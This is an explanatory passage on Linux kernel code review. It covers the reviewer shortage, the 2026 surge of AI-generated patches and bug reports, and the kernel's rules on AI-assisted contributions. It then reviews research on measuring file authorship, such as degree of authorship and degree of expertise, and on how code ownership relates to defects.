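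The figures for unreviewed patches probably overstate how many were neglected. A thread in the 2024 sample had about seven patches on average, and a reviewer who replied to one of them, or to the cover letter, may have read the others. Almost 70 per cent of the threads got a first reply within five hours. The paper also presents its own review tool, FLINT, which gives its authors a reason to stress the shortage of reviewers. Its introduction puts the share of unreviewed patches over the ten years at 73.87 per cent, which does not match the detailed results.

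In a sample of 20 review replies from each year, 92.7 per cent came from people and the rest from automatic tools. The largest group, 40 per cent of all replies, dealt with design, such as whether an approach would work, what drawbacks it would have and which unusual cases it missed. These comments often require specific knowledge of the subsystem. One reviewer pointed out that a function for keeping memory operations in order works only after certain kinds of atomic operation (a step that other processors cannot interrupt). The authors concluded that the bottleneck in reviewing was a lack of experts.

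Zhou and colleagues found that memory management was the most evenly shared of their seven folders, but in the e-mail count, which shows who does the reviewing, the work falls on a few people. Memory management may have changed in the meantime, but the methods could also explain the difference. If the same few names are listed for all of a folder's files, dividing the work equally among them makes the load look even, however much each person does.

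### AI-generated patches and bug reports

People can write a plausible patch in minutes with an AI tool, but a reviewer still has to work out whether it is right. Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026) reported on a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers. Those who ran projects with more than 50 contributors estimated that nearly a third of the changes they received were low-quality or AI-generated. Burnout was the main worry on these larger projects. The estimates do not separate low-quality patches from AI-generated ones.

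The kernel's networking maintainers said that AI activity had left them "completely overwhelmed", according to Phoronix's *Linux Networking Diverts 50+ Fixes To Next Kernel*. Shortly before the release of Linux 7.3 in October 2026, they put off more than 50 fixes until Linux 7.4 and asked the maintainers of smaller networking trees to send less. The pull request was still large, and Kicinski wrote to Torvalds that he was "pretty sure you won't be impressed" by its size. In November another developer joined the networking maintainers, according to NewsBreak's *Amid All The AI Generated Patches & Bug Reports*.

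The kernel's private mailing list for security faults had similar trouble in the spring. In May, Torvalds called it "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people were finding the same faults with the same tools, according to TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug hunters have ruined Linux security mailing list*. Developers spent their time forwarding reports or explaining that somebody had already fixed the fault. Torvalds asked reporters to read the documentation and write a patch as well. Kundu reports in *Linus Torvalds is fed up with AI-generated bug reports* that he also complained about late patches, because trivial fixes, some of them AI-generated, had made the fifth release candidate of Linux 7.1 unusually large. He said that even a trivial fix can break something, and that developers should be looking for regressions at that stage.

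Some of these reports are correct, but they still take work to deal with. Andrew Lunn, a networking developer, proposed deleting a group of drivers for ISA and PCMCIA network cards, mostly from the last century. Phoronix's *Linux May Drop Old Network Drivers* quotes his explanation that the drivers had been little trouble until newcomers began finding faults in them with AI and fuzzers (programs that feed random input to other software until it fails). Fixing the faults made little sense if nobody still used the cards. His patches would change 40 files and remove more than 27,000 lines, according to Maruccia's *Linux may drop legacy network drivers amid surge in AI-generated bug reports*.

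The code he wanted to remove includes the orphaned drivers for 8390-based cards. An orphaned driver takes little work until reports about it arrive, and then somebody has to learn how a thirty-year-old card works to judge them. Lunn proposed removing each driver in a separate patch, so that anyone who still has the hardware and is willing to maintain its driver can bring it back.

### Stoakes gives up most of his reviewing

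In November 2026 Lorenzo Stoakes announced that he would stop reviewing most memory-management patches for Linux. He works for Arm, has contributed to the kernel since 2014 and wrote a book about its memory management. He is giving up the subsystem's core code, Rust code, huge pages (memory handed out in large blocks), reclaim (recovering memory that programs no longer need) and a group of miscellaneous files, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties*. He will finish the patches he is working on and still help occasionally.

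He is also keeping the areas where he is a maintainer. CNews' *Загадили все ядро. Суперкрутой разработчик Linux прекратил работу из-за обилия ИИ-кода* (2026) adds that he passed the rest to four people and apologised, saying he had to relieve his inbox somehow.

Stoakes blamed the volume of AI-generated patches. He had once seen "slop", his word for careless AI output, only occasionally, but by November it was half or more of what he saw. A month earlier he had written that the real danger to the project was a thousand such submissions "that 2 or 3 people have to do something with". CNews gives a lower figure, 25 per cent of all requests to change the kernel, but cites no source. Stoakes's estimate covers only what reached him.

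AI was probably only part of the reason. In undated posts on the kernel developers' social network, Stoakes, posting as ljs, complained that the memory management sub-maintainers did the work but had no influence over the maintainer who held the power. He also wrote that they had repeatedly warned that this was causing burnout.

Andrew Morton had run memory management since before it was a separate subsystem. According to *A new era for memory-management maintainership*, he said on 21 April 2026 that he intended to begin stepping away, and a developers' meeting soon afterwards left many questions about the succession open. In March, Stoakes had already removed the last two sub-maintainers from the MAINTAINERS entry for the code that decides which memory to reclaim first, "to reflect the reality on the ground". He added reviewers instead, and the files still had sub-maintainers under other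 entries.

The reviewing load in memory management was therefore uneven, and the people who carried it were tired, before most of the AI-generated patches arrived. The older method used by Zhou and colleagues would miss Stoakes's withdrawal, because it counts only the people listed as maintainers in the MAINTAINERS file. He stopped reviewing outside the areas he maintains, so the method would show no change in his load or anyone else's.

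### Torvalds's view and the rules on AI

Torvalds has been more favourable to AI than many of his maintainers. In July 2026 he said he was willing to "absolutely put [his] foot down" against those who oppose it, and argued that an automatic reviewer had outperformed people and caught basic mistakes. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds posts his first AI-assisted patch to the Linux kernel* reports that in the autumn he used a large language model for one of his own patches, which deals with a slowdown when many processors read the same file at once. Torvalds reported a 23-fold gain in an artificial test but said no real workload would see anything like it.

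Unlike most people who send in a patch for an unfamiliar file, he could judge the model's output, because he had drafted his own solution in early 2024 and had been running it on his laptop ever since.

In November, Torvalds saw signs that the flood of bug reports might be easing. For the second release candidate of Linux 7.4, Alexei Starovoitov told him that BPF, which lets users run small, checked programs inside the kernel, had received more AI-written fixes than AI-written bug reports. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* quotes Torvalds cautioning that most other areas had probably not reached that point. A surplus of fixes over reports helps whoever triages bugs, but somebody still has to review the fixes.

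The kernel's written rules on AI come from the developers' 2025 Maintainers Summit. Levin, in *docs*, a commit to the kernel's documentation, set down what they had agreed. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* summarises the version that came with Linux 7.0:

- A human must review everything the AI tool produced and take responsibility for the patch.
- An AI tool may not add a "Signed-off-by" line, with which a contributor certifies the right to submit the code.
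- The patch must meet the kernel's licence, GPL-2.0-only.
- Patches that had help from AI should carry an "Assisted-by" line.

The last rule changed within the year. The line originally named the AI model, but in July Brauner (2026), in *coding-assistants*, reduced it to "Assisted-by: LLM" to avoid free advertising for the companies that sell models. The next day another developer, Jeff Layton, proposed dropping the requirement altogether. Pinchart (2026), in *Documentation*, quotes Layton's argument that the label was uninformative because not everybody used it, and Stoakes's reply that the same is true of every rule in the kernel. Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior maintainer, also objected. In a message in the same discussion, Kroah-Hartman (2026), *Documentation*, he explained that he wanted the label so that he could review such patches accordingly.

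On 8 October the Maintainers Summit agreed to drop the label for AI-assisted patches, according to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026). Only 1,884 of 18,533 changes, about 10 per cent, had carried it. Kicinski estimated that between a third and a half of networking patches were AI-generated, so either networking attracts far more of them than the rest of the kernel or many people left the label off. The kernel's documentation did not yet include the change on 16 October, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). A human is still responsible for every patch. Torvalds expects contributors to "understand what they are doing", but reviewers have no easy way to check that they do.

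Maintainers also use AI to help review patches. Sashiko, an automatic reviewer built on large language models, now comments on patches on many of the kernel's mailing lists. Kicinski wrote in August that he had secured a budget to review patches with Meta's models, with several models checking each patch to filter out invented faults, according to Hackaday's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026).

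False reports from review bots are still a problem in difficult subsystems. *Citation Needed* (Tabba, 2026), a talk proposal for the Linux Plumbers conference, describes a bot that finds real bugs but also confidently reports faults based on processor details that do not exist. A maintainer then has to spend time disproving the report, which Tabba considers worse than the bot missing a bug. Only the few experts whose time the bot is supposed to save can do this work.

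Vetter's point about review spreading knowledge applies here too. If one model writes a patch and another reviews it, the patch may be correct without anyone having learned anything about the code. In March, Morton proposed waiting longer before merging memory-management patches, so that Sashiko could comment, and requiring patch authors to respond to its comments. This would have made at least the author engage with the review. Stoakes and other sub-maintainers objected, according to the LWN article excerpted in Tux Machines' *LWN is Promoting LLM Slop* (2026).

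## Inferring who knows a file from its change history

Linux has no list of the people who understand each file, but researchers have tried to identify each file's *authors* from its commit history. They count anyone who created the file or made significant changes to it as an author. They often assume that these authors know the file, but that assumption needs its own evidence.

### Three simple rules

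Suppose that Ann creates a file and then changes it ten more times. Bob changes it five times, most recently last week.

One rule picks the last person to change the file, here Bob. Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2019) write in *Measuring and Analyzing Code Authorship in 1+118 Open Source Projects* that McDonald and Ackerman introduced it as the "Line 10 Rule". The rule would pick Bob even if his latest change only corrected a spelling mistake in a comment.

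Another rule uses git blame, a command that shows who last changed each line of the current version, and picks the person with the most lines. If Bob re-indents the whole file, git blame will normally show his name on every line, including the ones Ann wrote.

Researchers can also count commits. Ann made 11 of the 16, or 69 per cent. Re-indenting the file would add only one to Bob's count, but a one-word fix would add just as much as a complete rewrite.

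### The degree of authorship

The *degree of authorship* combines several kinds of evidence into one score. Fritz, Ou and Murphy (2009), in *Degree-of-Knowledge*, proposed its ingredients and estimated their weights. For one developer and one file:

DOA = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)

- FA, *first authorship*, is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise.
- DL, *deliveries*, is the number of later changes the developer made to the file.
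- AC, *acceptances*, is the number of changes other people made to it.
- ln is the natural logarithm, which makes each further change by other people cost the developer less than the one before.

Creating the file adds almost as much to a developer's score as seven later changes. Ann's score is 3.293 + 1.098 + 0.164 × 10 − 0.321 × ln 6, or about 5.46. Bob's is 3.293 + 0.164 × 5 − 0.321 × ln 12, or about 3.32, if Ann's creation of the file counts as one of her eleven changes.

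To decide who counts as an author, Avelino and colleagues divide each score by the highest score for the same file. This *normalised* score is 1 for Ann and 0.61 for Bob. An author needs a normalised score above 0.75 and an original score of at least 3.293. Bob's original score is just high enough, but his normalised score is too low, so Ann is the only author.

If Bob makes 20 changes instead of five, he scores 5.78 and Ann drops to 5.05. Her score is now 0.88 of his, so both are authors. (In their own worked example, Avelino and colleagues leave the creation of the file out of AC. Bob would then score 3.34 and 5.80, with the same result.)

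The threshold of 3.293 is the constant in the formula. Someone who did not create the file can reach it only by making enough changes to offset the deduction for other people's changes. If others have made 100 changes, they need ten of their own. Avelino and colleagues chose the 0.75 cut-off after inspecting 120 files from six popular projects, including Linux. They compared the scores with the output of git blame and found that a lower cut-off often included people who should not count as authors.

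A file's creator loses authorship slowly. Suppose Ann creates a file and never changes it again. Her score starts at 4.39, and ten changes by other people lower it to 3.62. If one person makes all the changes, Ann stops being an author at the eleventh change, because her score falls below three quarters of that person's. If thirty people make one change each, she remains the only author until the thirtieth change, after which the file has no author.

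If nobody else changes a file, its author keeps that status forever, because the formula doesn't include time. This is a problem for stable old code such as fan.c, which could go for years without needing a patch. Daniel would keep his full score for it long after he had forgotten why the code makes the fan wait.

The score also has no upper limit. If Bob made 100 changes to the original file, he would score 18.9. Ann, who created the file and changed it ten times, would score 4.55, only half a point less than when Bob had made 20 changes, but she would no longer count as an author.

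### Where the weights come from

Fritz and colleagues estimated the weights using ratings from seven professional developers who were building a Java system. For each developer, the researchers randomly picked 40 classes, methods and fields that the developer had recently worked with. These pieces of code are usually smaller than a file. The developers rated their knowledge of each piece from 1 to 5. A rating of 5 meant that they could reproduce the code without looking at it, 3 that they would have to investigate first, and 1 that they did not know it. After discarding unsuitable pieces, the researchers had 246 ratings.

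They then used linear regression to find the weights that best predicted the ratings. All three authorship terms were statistically significant, and creating the code had the largest effect. But the whole model explained only 25 per cent of the variation in the ratings. Its standard error was 1.17 points, which is large on a scale that runs from 1 to 5. When they tried the same weights on two developers at another site, the correlation between the predictions and the ratings was 0.38. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the model put the pieces in exactly the right order.)

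The regression also had a fourth term, *degree of interest*, which measured how often and how recently a developer had selected or edited the code in their programming tool. The term narrowly missed statistical significance, perhaps because only 7 per cent of the rated pieces had a positive value. Avelino and colleagues left it out and kept the other weights unchanged. Measuring it requires a plug-in on each developer's computer, which is impractical for a project as large as Linux.

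Joon learned fan.c by reading it, so only the omitted term could have given him any credit. On a typical day, each developer in the study had about 43 pieces of code with a positive degree of interest, and had created or changed only 11 of them in the previous three months. At the second site the overlap was only 7 per cent. Developers spend much of their time with code they did not write, and they presumably learn something about it.

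The setting was also very different from Linux. The researchers used about three months of history, and the first team had a strong tradition of individual code ownership. The same weights may not suit whole files of C code with more than a decade of commits by thousands of people.

Fritz and colleagues also tested whether their full score could find the expert on a Java package (a group of related classes). They asked developers to name the person who knew each package best and compared the answers with the highest scorers. Where the developers named one person, the highest scorer matched 55 per cent of the time. On the packages where the full score and a simple count of changes picked different people, the full score matched the developers' answers 49 per cent of the time and the simple count 24 per cent. Some developers admitted to guessing, so the answers were not a perfect standard.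 Two developers talked about who "owns" a package and two about who "knows the most", as if these meant the same thing.

### Checking the scores against developers' own ratings

Cury, Avelino and colleagues ran a larger test in *Identifying Source Code File Experts* (2022). They e-mailed 7,803 developers of 111 open-source projects and got 501 replies, with 1,024 ratings of how well a developer knew a file. They also got 163 ratings from two projects at Ericsson, the telecoms company. They used the same rating scale as the 2009 experiment and counted anyone who chose 4 or 5 as an expert.

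Creating a file correlated most strongly with knowledge of it (0.33), followed by the number of lines the developer had added (0.31) and the number of their lines still in the file (0.29). The number of commits, which most studies rely on, had a correlation of only 0.20. Developers tended to know less about a file when more days had passed since their last commit (−0.24) and when the file was larger (−0.21). All these correlations are weak, so no single measure is enough to judge how well an individual developer knows a file.

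Cury and colleagues then compared methods of identifying experts. *Precision* is the share of the people a method picks who are experts, and *recall* is the share of all the experts that it finds. In the open-source projects, the degree of authorship had a precision of 55 per cent and a recall of 97 per cent. Naming everyone who had ever changed the file would have done about as well, with a precision of 54 per cent and a recall of 100 per cent, because 54 per cent of the people in the sample had rated themselves as experts.

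The cut-off partly explains this. The researchers chose the one with the best overall balance of precision and recall, a normalised score of 0.1, which selected nearly everyone. A cut-off of 0.75 would have been much more selective. At Ericsson, where the best cut-off was 0.7, the score did help. Its precision was 61 per cent, compared with 47 per cent for naming everyone, and its recall was 77 per cent. Machine learning models that used file size and the time since the last change reached precisions of 69 to 73 per cent in the open-source projects, but had no clear advantage at Ericsson.

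Avelino and colleagues report that the degree of authorship, commit counts and git blame did about equally well in an earlier test with 159 developers and 654 files. The degree of authorship was right 62 per cent of the time in the open-source projects, at a cut-off of 0.75.

None of these surveys could have found Joon, because the researchers asked only people who had changed the files. Past reviews do seem to be useful evidence, though. According to Cury and colleagues, Hannebauer and colleagues compared eight methods for recommending reviewers in Firefox, Android, OpenStack and Qt, and the two based on past reviews did better than the six based on past changes. Choosing a reviewer is not quite the same as finding the person who knows a file best, but the result suggests that commit counts miss some evidence of who knows a file.

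### How developers forget code

In 1885 the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus described a *forgetting curve*, in which people lose much of what they learn soon afterwards and the rest more slowly. In *Do You Remember This Source Code?*, Krüger, Wiemann and colleagues (2018) investigated whether the curve also applies to code. Their data came from ten open-source projects, according to Cury and colleagues. Krüger and colleagues looked at how often a developer had changed a file, how much others had changed it, how much of the current version the developer had written, and whether the developer kept track of other people's changes. Cury and colleagues list this study among those that found file size and the time since the last change important for estimating knowledge.

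They built both into a newer score, the *degree of expertise*. Cury and Avelino (2024), in *Knowledge Islands*, give it as:

DOE = 5.28223 + 0.23173 × ln(1 + Adds) + 0.36151 × FA − 0.19421 × ln(1 + NumDays) − 0.28761 × ln(Size)

Adds is the number of lines the developer has added to the file, and FA is again 1 for the file's creator. NumDays is the number of days since the developer's last commit to the file, and Size is the file's length in lines of code. Counting lines instead of commits distinguishes a rewrite from a one-word fix, but the formula also credits developers with lines an AI tool wrote for them.

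Suppose Daniel created fan.c and added 450 lines to it, and the file now has 500 lines. His score is 5.14 one day after his last change, 4.13 after a year and 3.70 after nine years, so most of the drop comes in the first year. His degree of authorship would not change over that time if nobody else touched the file.

However, the degree of expertise can overcorrect. A stranger who added five lines to fan.c yesterday would score 3.78, slightly more than Daniel. The stranger might know those five lines well and nothing about the rest of the file. Daniel has forgotten the details but could probably recover them by rereading his code. Neither score measures how quickly a person could relearn a file.

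### The authors of Linux

Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing Code Authorship*, applied the degree of authorship to 56 releases of Linux, from 2.6.12 in 2005 to 4.7 in 2016. Up to the last of these, 13,436 people had contributed, but only 3,459 of them, or 26 per cent, were authors of at least one file. The others had made changes too small or too few to count. The 2019 paper covers ten more releases, up to Linux 4.17:

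| | Avelino and colleagues, 2017 | Avelino and colleagues, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Last release studied | 4.7 (July 2016) | 4.17 (June 2018) |
| Developers | 13,436 | 15,873 |
| Share who were authors | 26% | 26% |
| Share of files, first to last release | Torvalds: 45% to 10% | Top ten authors: 43% to 14% |
| Gini coefficient, first to last release | 0.88 to 0.78 | 0.82 to 0.75 |
| Specialists among all authors | 61–64% | 71–76% |
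| Specialists among authors in the core | 13% | 17% |

The Gini coefficient here measures how unequally files are divided among authors. It would be 0 if all authors had the same number of files and 1 if one person had them all. It fell in both studies but remained high. In the 2017 study, half of the authors had three files or fewer in nearly every release, while in the last release 3 per cent had more than 100. The coefficient leaves out the three quarters of contributors who have no files. Including them would raise the figure for Linux 4.7 from 0.78 to about 0.94.

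Torvalds's share fell partly because he handed work over to others. The 2017 paper notes that he now spends more time checking and combining patches than writing code. But the records also overstated his early share. The kernel's developers began using git in 2005, and the researchers joined an older archive of 64,468 commits to the git history. In the 2019 paper, they reported that many of the older commits were whole releases that Torvalds had imported in one go. One such commit mentioned five other developers, but git listed Torvalds as the author of everything in it.

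Under the formula, this made Torvalds the creator of every new file in those imports. For the 2019 paper, the researchers discarded 1,206 early commits and 4,366 files whose creators they could not identify. The ten leading authors together then had 43 per cent of the files in the first release, less than the 45 per cent the 2017 paper had given to Torvalds alone. Some of the 10 per cent he still had in 2016 may have been imported files that few people had changed since.

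The formula also depends on recognising the same person under different names. One developer's e-mail address appeared with six spellings of his name, and the researchers merged such identities automatically. They used the author named in each commit rather than the committer, which is sensible but doesn't resolve cases like the BusyBox patches that the maintainer had rewritten.

To check the formula, Avelino and colleagues compared the authors it picked in Linux 4.17 with those picked by a rule based on the number of commits. The two methods picked the same authors for 58 per cent of the files and entirely different ones for 9 per cent. For most of the other files, one list contained everyone on the other plus some extra people. The agreement is fair, but both methods use the same commits, so they could easily make the same mistakes.

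### Specialists and the core

Avelino and colleagues call an author a *specialist* if all of the author's files are in one subsystem, meaning one of six very large parts of the kernel, such as drivers, networking or the core. These subsystems are much broader than the entries in the MAINTAINERS file. An author of two unrelated drivers is therefore a specialist, while someone who writes one driver and a little processor code for the same device is a *generalist*. Half of the authors have at most three files, and anyone with a single file must be a specialist, so part of the high proportion of specialists follows from the definition.

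The increase in specialists between the two studies probably comes more from a change in method than from a change in the developers. The 2019 paper excluded the include folder, which holds header files for all parts of the kernel. In the earlier study, someone who wrote a network driver and its header in that folder could look like a generalist.

The core, which includes memory management and the scheduler (the code that decides which program runs next), has the fewest specialists. In Linux 4.7, 87 per cent of its authors also had files elsewhere. Avelino and colleagues suggest that knowing the kernel's central features lets people work on other subsystems. Developers may also move to the core after learning about several other parts, or change it to get their own driver to work. The data fit all these explanations. The maintainer who told Zhou and colleagues that memory-management developers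 were more specialised meant that they had deeper experience, not that they stayed in one part of the kernel.

In Linux 4.17, 27 per cent of files had more than one author, and a quarter of the authors shared no file with anyone else. Most of these solitary authors worked on drivers, and few had more than three files.

### 118 other projects

In the 2019 paper, Avelino and colleagues also applied the formula to 118 popular projects on GitHub, a code-sharing website, excluding those with fewer than ten authors or only one top-level folder. Authors made up a median of 21 per cent of a project's contributors, and between 15 and 32 per cent in the middle half of the projects. The median Gini coefficient was 0.79. Linux 4.17 had a coefficient of 0.75, and three quarters of the projects had one at least that high, so files are spread slightly more evenly among the authors in Linux than in most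 of the other projects.

The median share of specialists was 67 per cent, with each top-level folder counted as a subsystem. The comparable share for Linux was 74 per cent.

Some of the exceptions have plausible explanations. In IntelliJ, a programming tool made by JetBrains, 60 per cent of the contributors were authors. The researchers point out that projects with a high proportion of authors usually have many paid developers, who can be expected to do more than send in an occasional fix. Faker, a program with 180 authors, had a Gini coefficient of only 0.54. It has a small core and many separate plug-ins written by its community, so many people can each write a complete plug-in without learning much about the rest of the program.

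More recently, Pilone, Raglianti and colleagues argued in *Revisiting Code Authorship in Large FLOSS Projects* that it is still unclear how the concentration of authorship in single files, modules and whole projects changes over time. The level matters in Linux. Its files are spread across thousands of authors, and no small group has most of them any more, but 73 per cent of the files in Linux 4.17 had only one author or none.

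## Whether code with a clear owner has fewer defects

A file with a single author is vulnerable because that person may leave, but it may also have fewer defects. Somebody who makes most of the changes to a file should know it well enough not to break it, while a stranger might delete something like the delay in fan.c without knowing why it is there. Researchers have compared commit histories with bug records to test whether code has more defects when many people change it and each of them knows little about it.

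### Windows Vista and Windows 7

In 2011 Bird, Nagappan and colleagues, in *Don't Touch My Code!*, made the best-known test, using two versions of Microsoft Windows. They studied *binaries*, the compiled files that make up Windows, such as programs, shared libraries and drivers. For each binary they calculated four measures:

- *Ownership*: the share of the commits made by the person with the most commits.
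- *Major*: the number of people who made more than 5 per cent of the commits.
- *Minor*: the number of people who made less than 5 per cent.
- *Total*: the number of people who made any.

Suppose two binaries have 100 commits each, and one developer made 60 of the commits to each binary. In the first binary, one other developer made the remaining 40. In the second binary, four other people made eight each and eight more made one each. Ownership is 60 per cent for both, but the first binary has two major contributors and no minor ones, while the second has five major and eight minor contributors.

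Bird and colleagues compared these measures with the number of failures before and after release. Because large, complicated and frequently changed binaries fail more often anyway, they first built a regression model that predicted failures from a binary's size, complexity and *churn* (how much of the code had changed). They then added the ownership measures and checked how much the predictions improved.

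In both versions of Windows, more minor contributors were associated with more failures before and after release, and a larger share for the top contributor was associated with fewer. The number of major contributors was only weakly related to failures. Wilson (2011), in a review also titled *Don't Touch My Code!*, quotes the researchers' remark that minor contributors correlated with defects more strongly than any other metric Microsoft collected.

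The two imaginary binaries suggest why minor contributors might matter more than the top share. When the top share is 60 per cent, the other 40 commits could have come from an experienced colleague or from a dozen strangers. Bird and colleagues expected minor contributors to one binary to be major contributors to another connected to it, because somebody who works on a program may need a change in a library it uses and make that change without knowing the library well.

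Part of the difference may be arithmetic, though. A person with one commit falls below 5 per cent only if the binary has at least 21 commits, so a binary with fewer can't have any minor contributors, while a busy one can have dozens. The number of minor contributors therefore partly measures how many commits a binary has. The top contributor's share can be 60 per cent with ten commits or ten thousand.

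The effect also varied between projects. A year earlier, the same five researchers had compared Vista with the Eclipse programming tool and the Firefox browser in *An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality* (Gall, Devanbu and colleagues, 2010). They found a relationship between ownership and faults in all three, but its strength depended on how the project developed its software.

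### Repeating the test on files

Foucault, Falleri and Blanc, in *Code Ownership in Open-Source Software*, looked for the same pattern in seven open-source Java projects and mostly did not find it. Depending on the measure, between none and slightly under half of the projects had a significant correlation between ownership and faults. Module size seemed to matter much more. They attributed the missing correlation to how work was distributed, particularly to "heroes", developers who do most of the work on a project. If a hero dominates nearly every module, ownership presumably varies too little to explain which modules have faults.

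Greiler, Herzig and Czerwonka (2015), in *Code Ownership and Software Quality*, thought the 5 per cent threshold was also to blame. Foucault and his co-authors had kept the limit that Bird and colleagues chose for binaries, although a source file usually has far fewer contributors than a binary. Greiler and colleagues raised it to 50 per cent and studied the files and directories of four Microsoft products: Office, Office365, Exchange and Windows. They excluded bug fixes when they calculated ownership because they thought bug fixes were weak evidence of who owns the code, but including them made little difference.

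Their results supported the original study. They trained a model on the ownership measures to pick out files that had needed at least one bug fix. Of the files it picked, 74 per cent had needed one, but it found only 38 per cent of all such files. For directories the figures were 76 and 60 per cent. The most useful measures were the number of contributors and the smallest share any one of them had contributed. Greiler and colleagues warn that these are correlations and don't show what caused the bugs. The model used only ownership measures, so the results also don't show whether adding ownership would improve a prediction based on size and activity.

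*On the usefulness of ownership metrics in open-source software projects* (Foucault, Teyton and colleagues, 2015) made that comparison with new data from seven open-source projects. This time there was a relationship between ownership and quality, but the ownership measures contributed little compared with the lines of code, the number of changes since the last release and the number of developers.

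A more recent replication comes from Brightsquid, a Canadian company that makes secure communication software for healthcare. Koana, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Ownership Models in Software Teams*, reviewed 79 papers on ownership, only three of which came with both their code and their data. They then repeated three of the studies, including those by Bird and by Greiler, on nine of the company's projects. These are the average correlations they found between each measure and the number of bugs in a file:

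| Measure | Correlation with bugs |
|---|---|
| Top contributor's share | −0.63 |
| Total contributors | 0.69 |
| Major contributors (above 5%) | 0.68 |
| Minor contributors (below 5%) | 0.17 |
| Minor contributors (below 50%) | 0.47 |
| Churn | 0.39 |
| Complexity | 0.32 |
| Lines of code | 0.30 |

This looks like the reverse of the Windows result, since bugs are associated with major contributors and hardly at all with minor ones. Koana and colleagues attribute this to Brightsquid's practice of giving a customer's request to a developer who knows that customer, which makes it normal for developers to change files they rarely work on.

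The threshold is a simpler explanation. A file needs at least 21 commits before anyone can count as a minor contributor to it, and few files in these small projects can have had that many. Almost everybody who touches a file then counts as a major contributor, which would explain why the figures for major and total contributors are nearly the same, both on average and in most projects. When the researchers raised the threshold to 50 per cent, the correlation for minor contributors rose to 0.47. The total number of developers has the highest correlation with bugs in their results, although their abstract reports no strong link between the two.

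Koana and colleagues also tested whether the ownership measures helped explain bugs beyond what size, churn and complexity could. Those three alone explained an average of 58 per cent of the variation in bugs. Adding either the total number of contributors or the number of minor ones raised the figure to about 66 per cent. But most of that gain came from one project, where the figure rose from 51 to 91 per cent. Only two developers had worked on that project, so each file could have only one or two contributors. Without that project, the average would rise from 59 to about 63 per cent.

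### Counting lines and reviews

These studies all measure ownership by commits. Rahman and Devanbu (2011), in *Ownership, Experience and Defects*, instead looked at the code that developers later changed to fix bugs, and asked whether one person or several had written it. Such code was more strongly associated with a single author, which is some evidence against the idea that having too many contributors makes a file worse. They also found that an author's experience with the file mattered more than general experience, so the changes to worry about were those made by one person who hardly knew the file.

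Counting commits and counting lines can lead to very different owners. Thongtanunam and Tantithamthavorn (2024), in a paper also titled *Code Ownership*, compared the two methods in 25 releases of seven open-source projects. They counted only commits from the period leading up to each release, and used git blame to count lines. In five of the seven projects, the two lists of developers for the typical file had nobody in common, mainly because between 19 and 67 per cent of the files had not changed in that period. If fan.c went through a release unchanged, Daniel would still own it by line count, but it would have no owner by commit count.

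They then trained models to predict which files would have defects, using ownership and 59 measures of the code and its recent changes. Commit-based ownership was the most important predictor, and line-based ownership came sixth. Thongtanunam and Tantithamthavorn recommend using commits to plan quality work and lines to decide who gets credit for the code.

Commit-based ownership may help predict defects partly because it indicates whether anybody changed the file. Unchanged files have no commit-based owner, and only 2 per cent of them had defects in the median release. The researchers included the number of commits among their 59 measures, but before training they removed measures that overlapped too much with others. If they removed the number of commits, ownership could have stood in for it.

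Joon would not appear in either list because he has never changed fan.c. Thongtanunam, McIntosh and colleagues (2016), in *Revisiting Code Ownership and its Relationship with Software Quality*, tried to give people like him credit. They studied six releases of Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and OpenStack, a system for running cloud computers. Both projects record in detail who reviewed each change, and the researchers used only modules in which every change had been reviewed.

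They gave each developer two scores for a module. The first was the usual share of its commits. The second was a share of its reviewing, with the credit for each change split among its reviewers. If a module had 100 changes and Joon was one of two reviewers on 60 of them, his review share would be 60 × 1/2 ÷ 100, or 30 per cent. With a limit of 5 per cent for both scores, he would be a minor author and a major reviewer. (They also tried splitting the credit by the number of comments each reviewer had made.)

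Between 67 and 86 per cent of a module's contributors had written none of its changes, but they had taken part in reviewing 21 to 39 per cent of them. Between 13 and 58 per cent of the people who would be classed as minor contributors by their commits were major reviewers. Modules without defects after release tended to have a larger proportion of these minor authors who reviewed a lot, while modules with defects tended to have more people who neither wrote nor reviewed much. The relationship between defects and people who did little of either was strong even after the researchers allowed for size, churn and how widely the changes were scattered across files.

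This is probably the best evidence that knowledge of the code matters, not just the number of people working on it. A count of commits treats Joon and an occasional contributor alike, but defects were associated with the occasional contributors. Using a proportion of contributors only partly avoids the problem that simple counts grow with activity. If 30 people shared a busy module equally, each would have about 3 per cent, and the method would class all of them as minor.

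### Large, busy and difficult code

Large files have more room for both bugs and contributors. *Faults in Linux 2.6* (Palix, Thomas and colleagues, 2014) adjusts for size in a way that none of the ownership studies does. The researchers ran automatic checkers over every version of Linux from 2.6.0 (2003) to 3.0 (2011), then divided the number of faults of each kind by the number of places where that kind could have occurred. One checker looked for code that uses the result of a function without first testing whether the function had failed. Suppose one file calls such functions 200 times and omits the test four times, while another calls them ten times and omits it once. The first file would look worse in a study that counts bugs, but its fault rate is 2 per cent and the other's is 10 per cent.

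The Linux kernel more than doubled in size over those years, yet its faults per line fell. An earlier study of versions up to 2.4.1 had found up to seven times as many of certain faults in drivers as in other directories, but by 2011 the rate in drivers was lower than in file systems or processor-specific code. Many people of varying experience write drivers, so this result is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that more strangers mean more faults. However, the checkers Palix and colleagues used cover only about a dozen simple kinds of mistake and would miss an error like deleting the delay in fan.c.

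An automatic checker finds faults even in code that hardly anyone runs, whereas users report more bugs in code that many people use. Popular code probably attracts more contributors too. Bug reports also come late. The faults that Palix and colleagues tracked survived two and a half to three years on average, so a study covering only the months after a release will miss many of them.

Activity is harder to separate from ownership than size is. A file with a single commit has one contributor, who owns all of it. To have a low top share or many minor contributors, a file needs many commits, and each commit is another chance to introduce a bug. Adding churn to a regression removes some of this effect, but may remove too much. If a mistake by someone new to the file leads to three rounds of repairs, those repairs count as churn, and the regression will attribute the harm to activity instead of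 to the newcomer's mistake.

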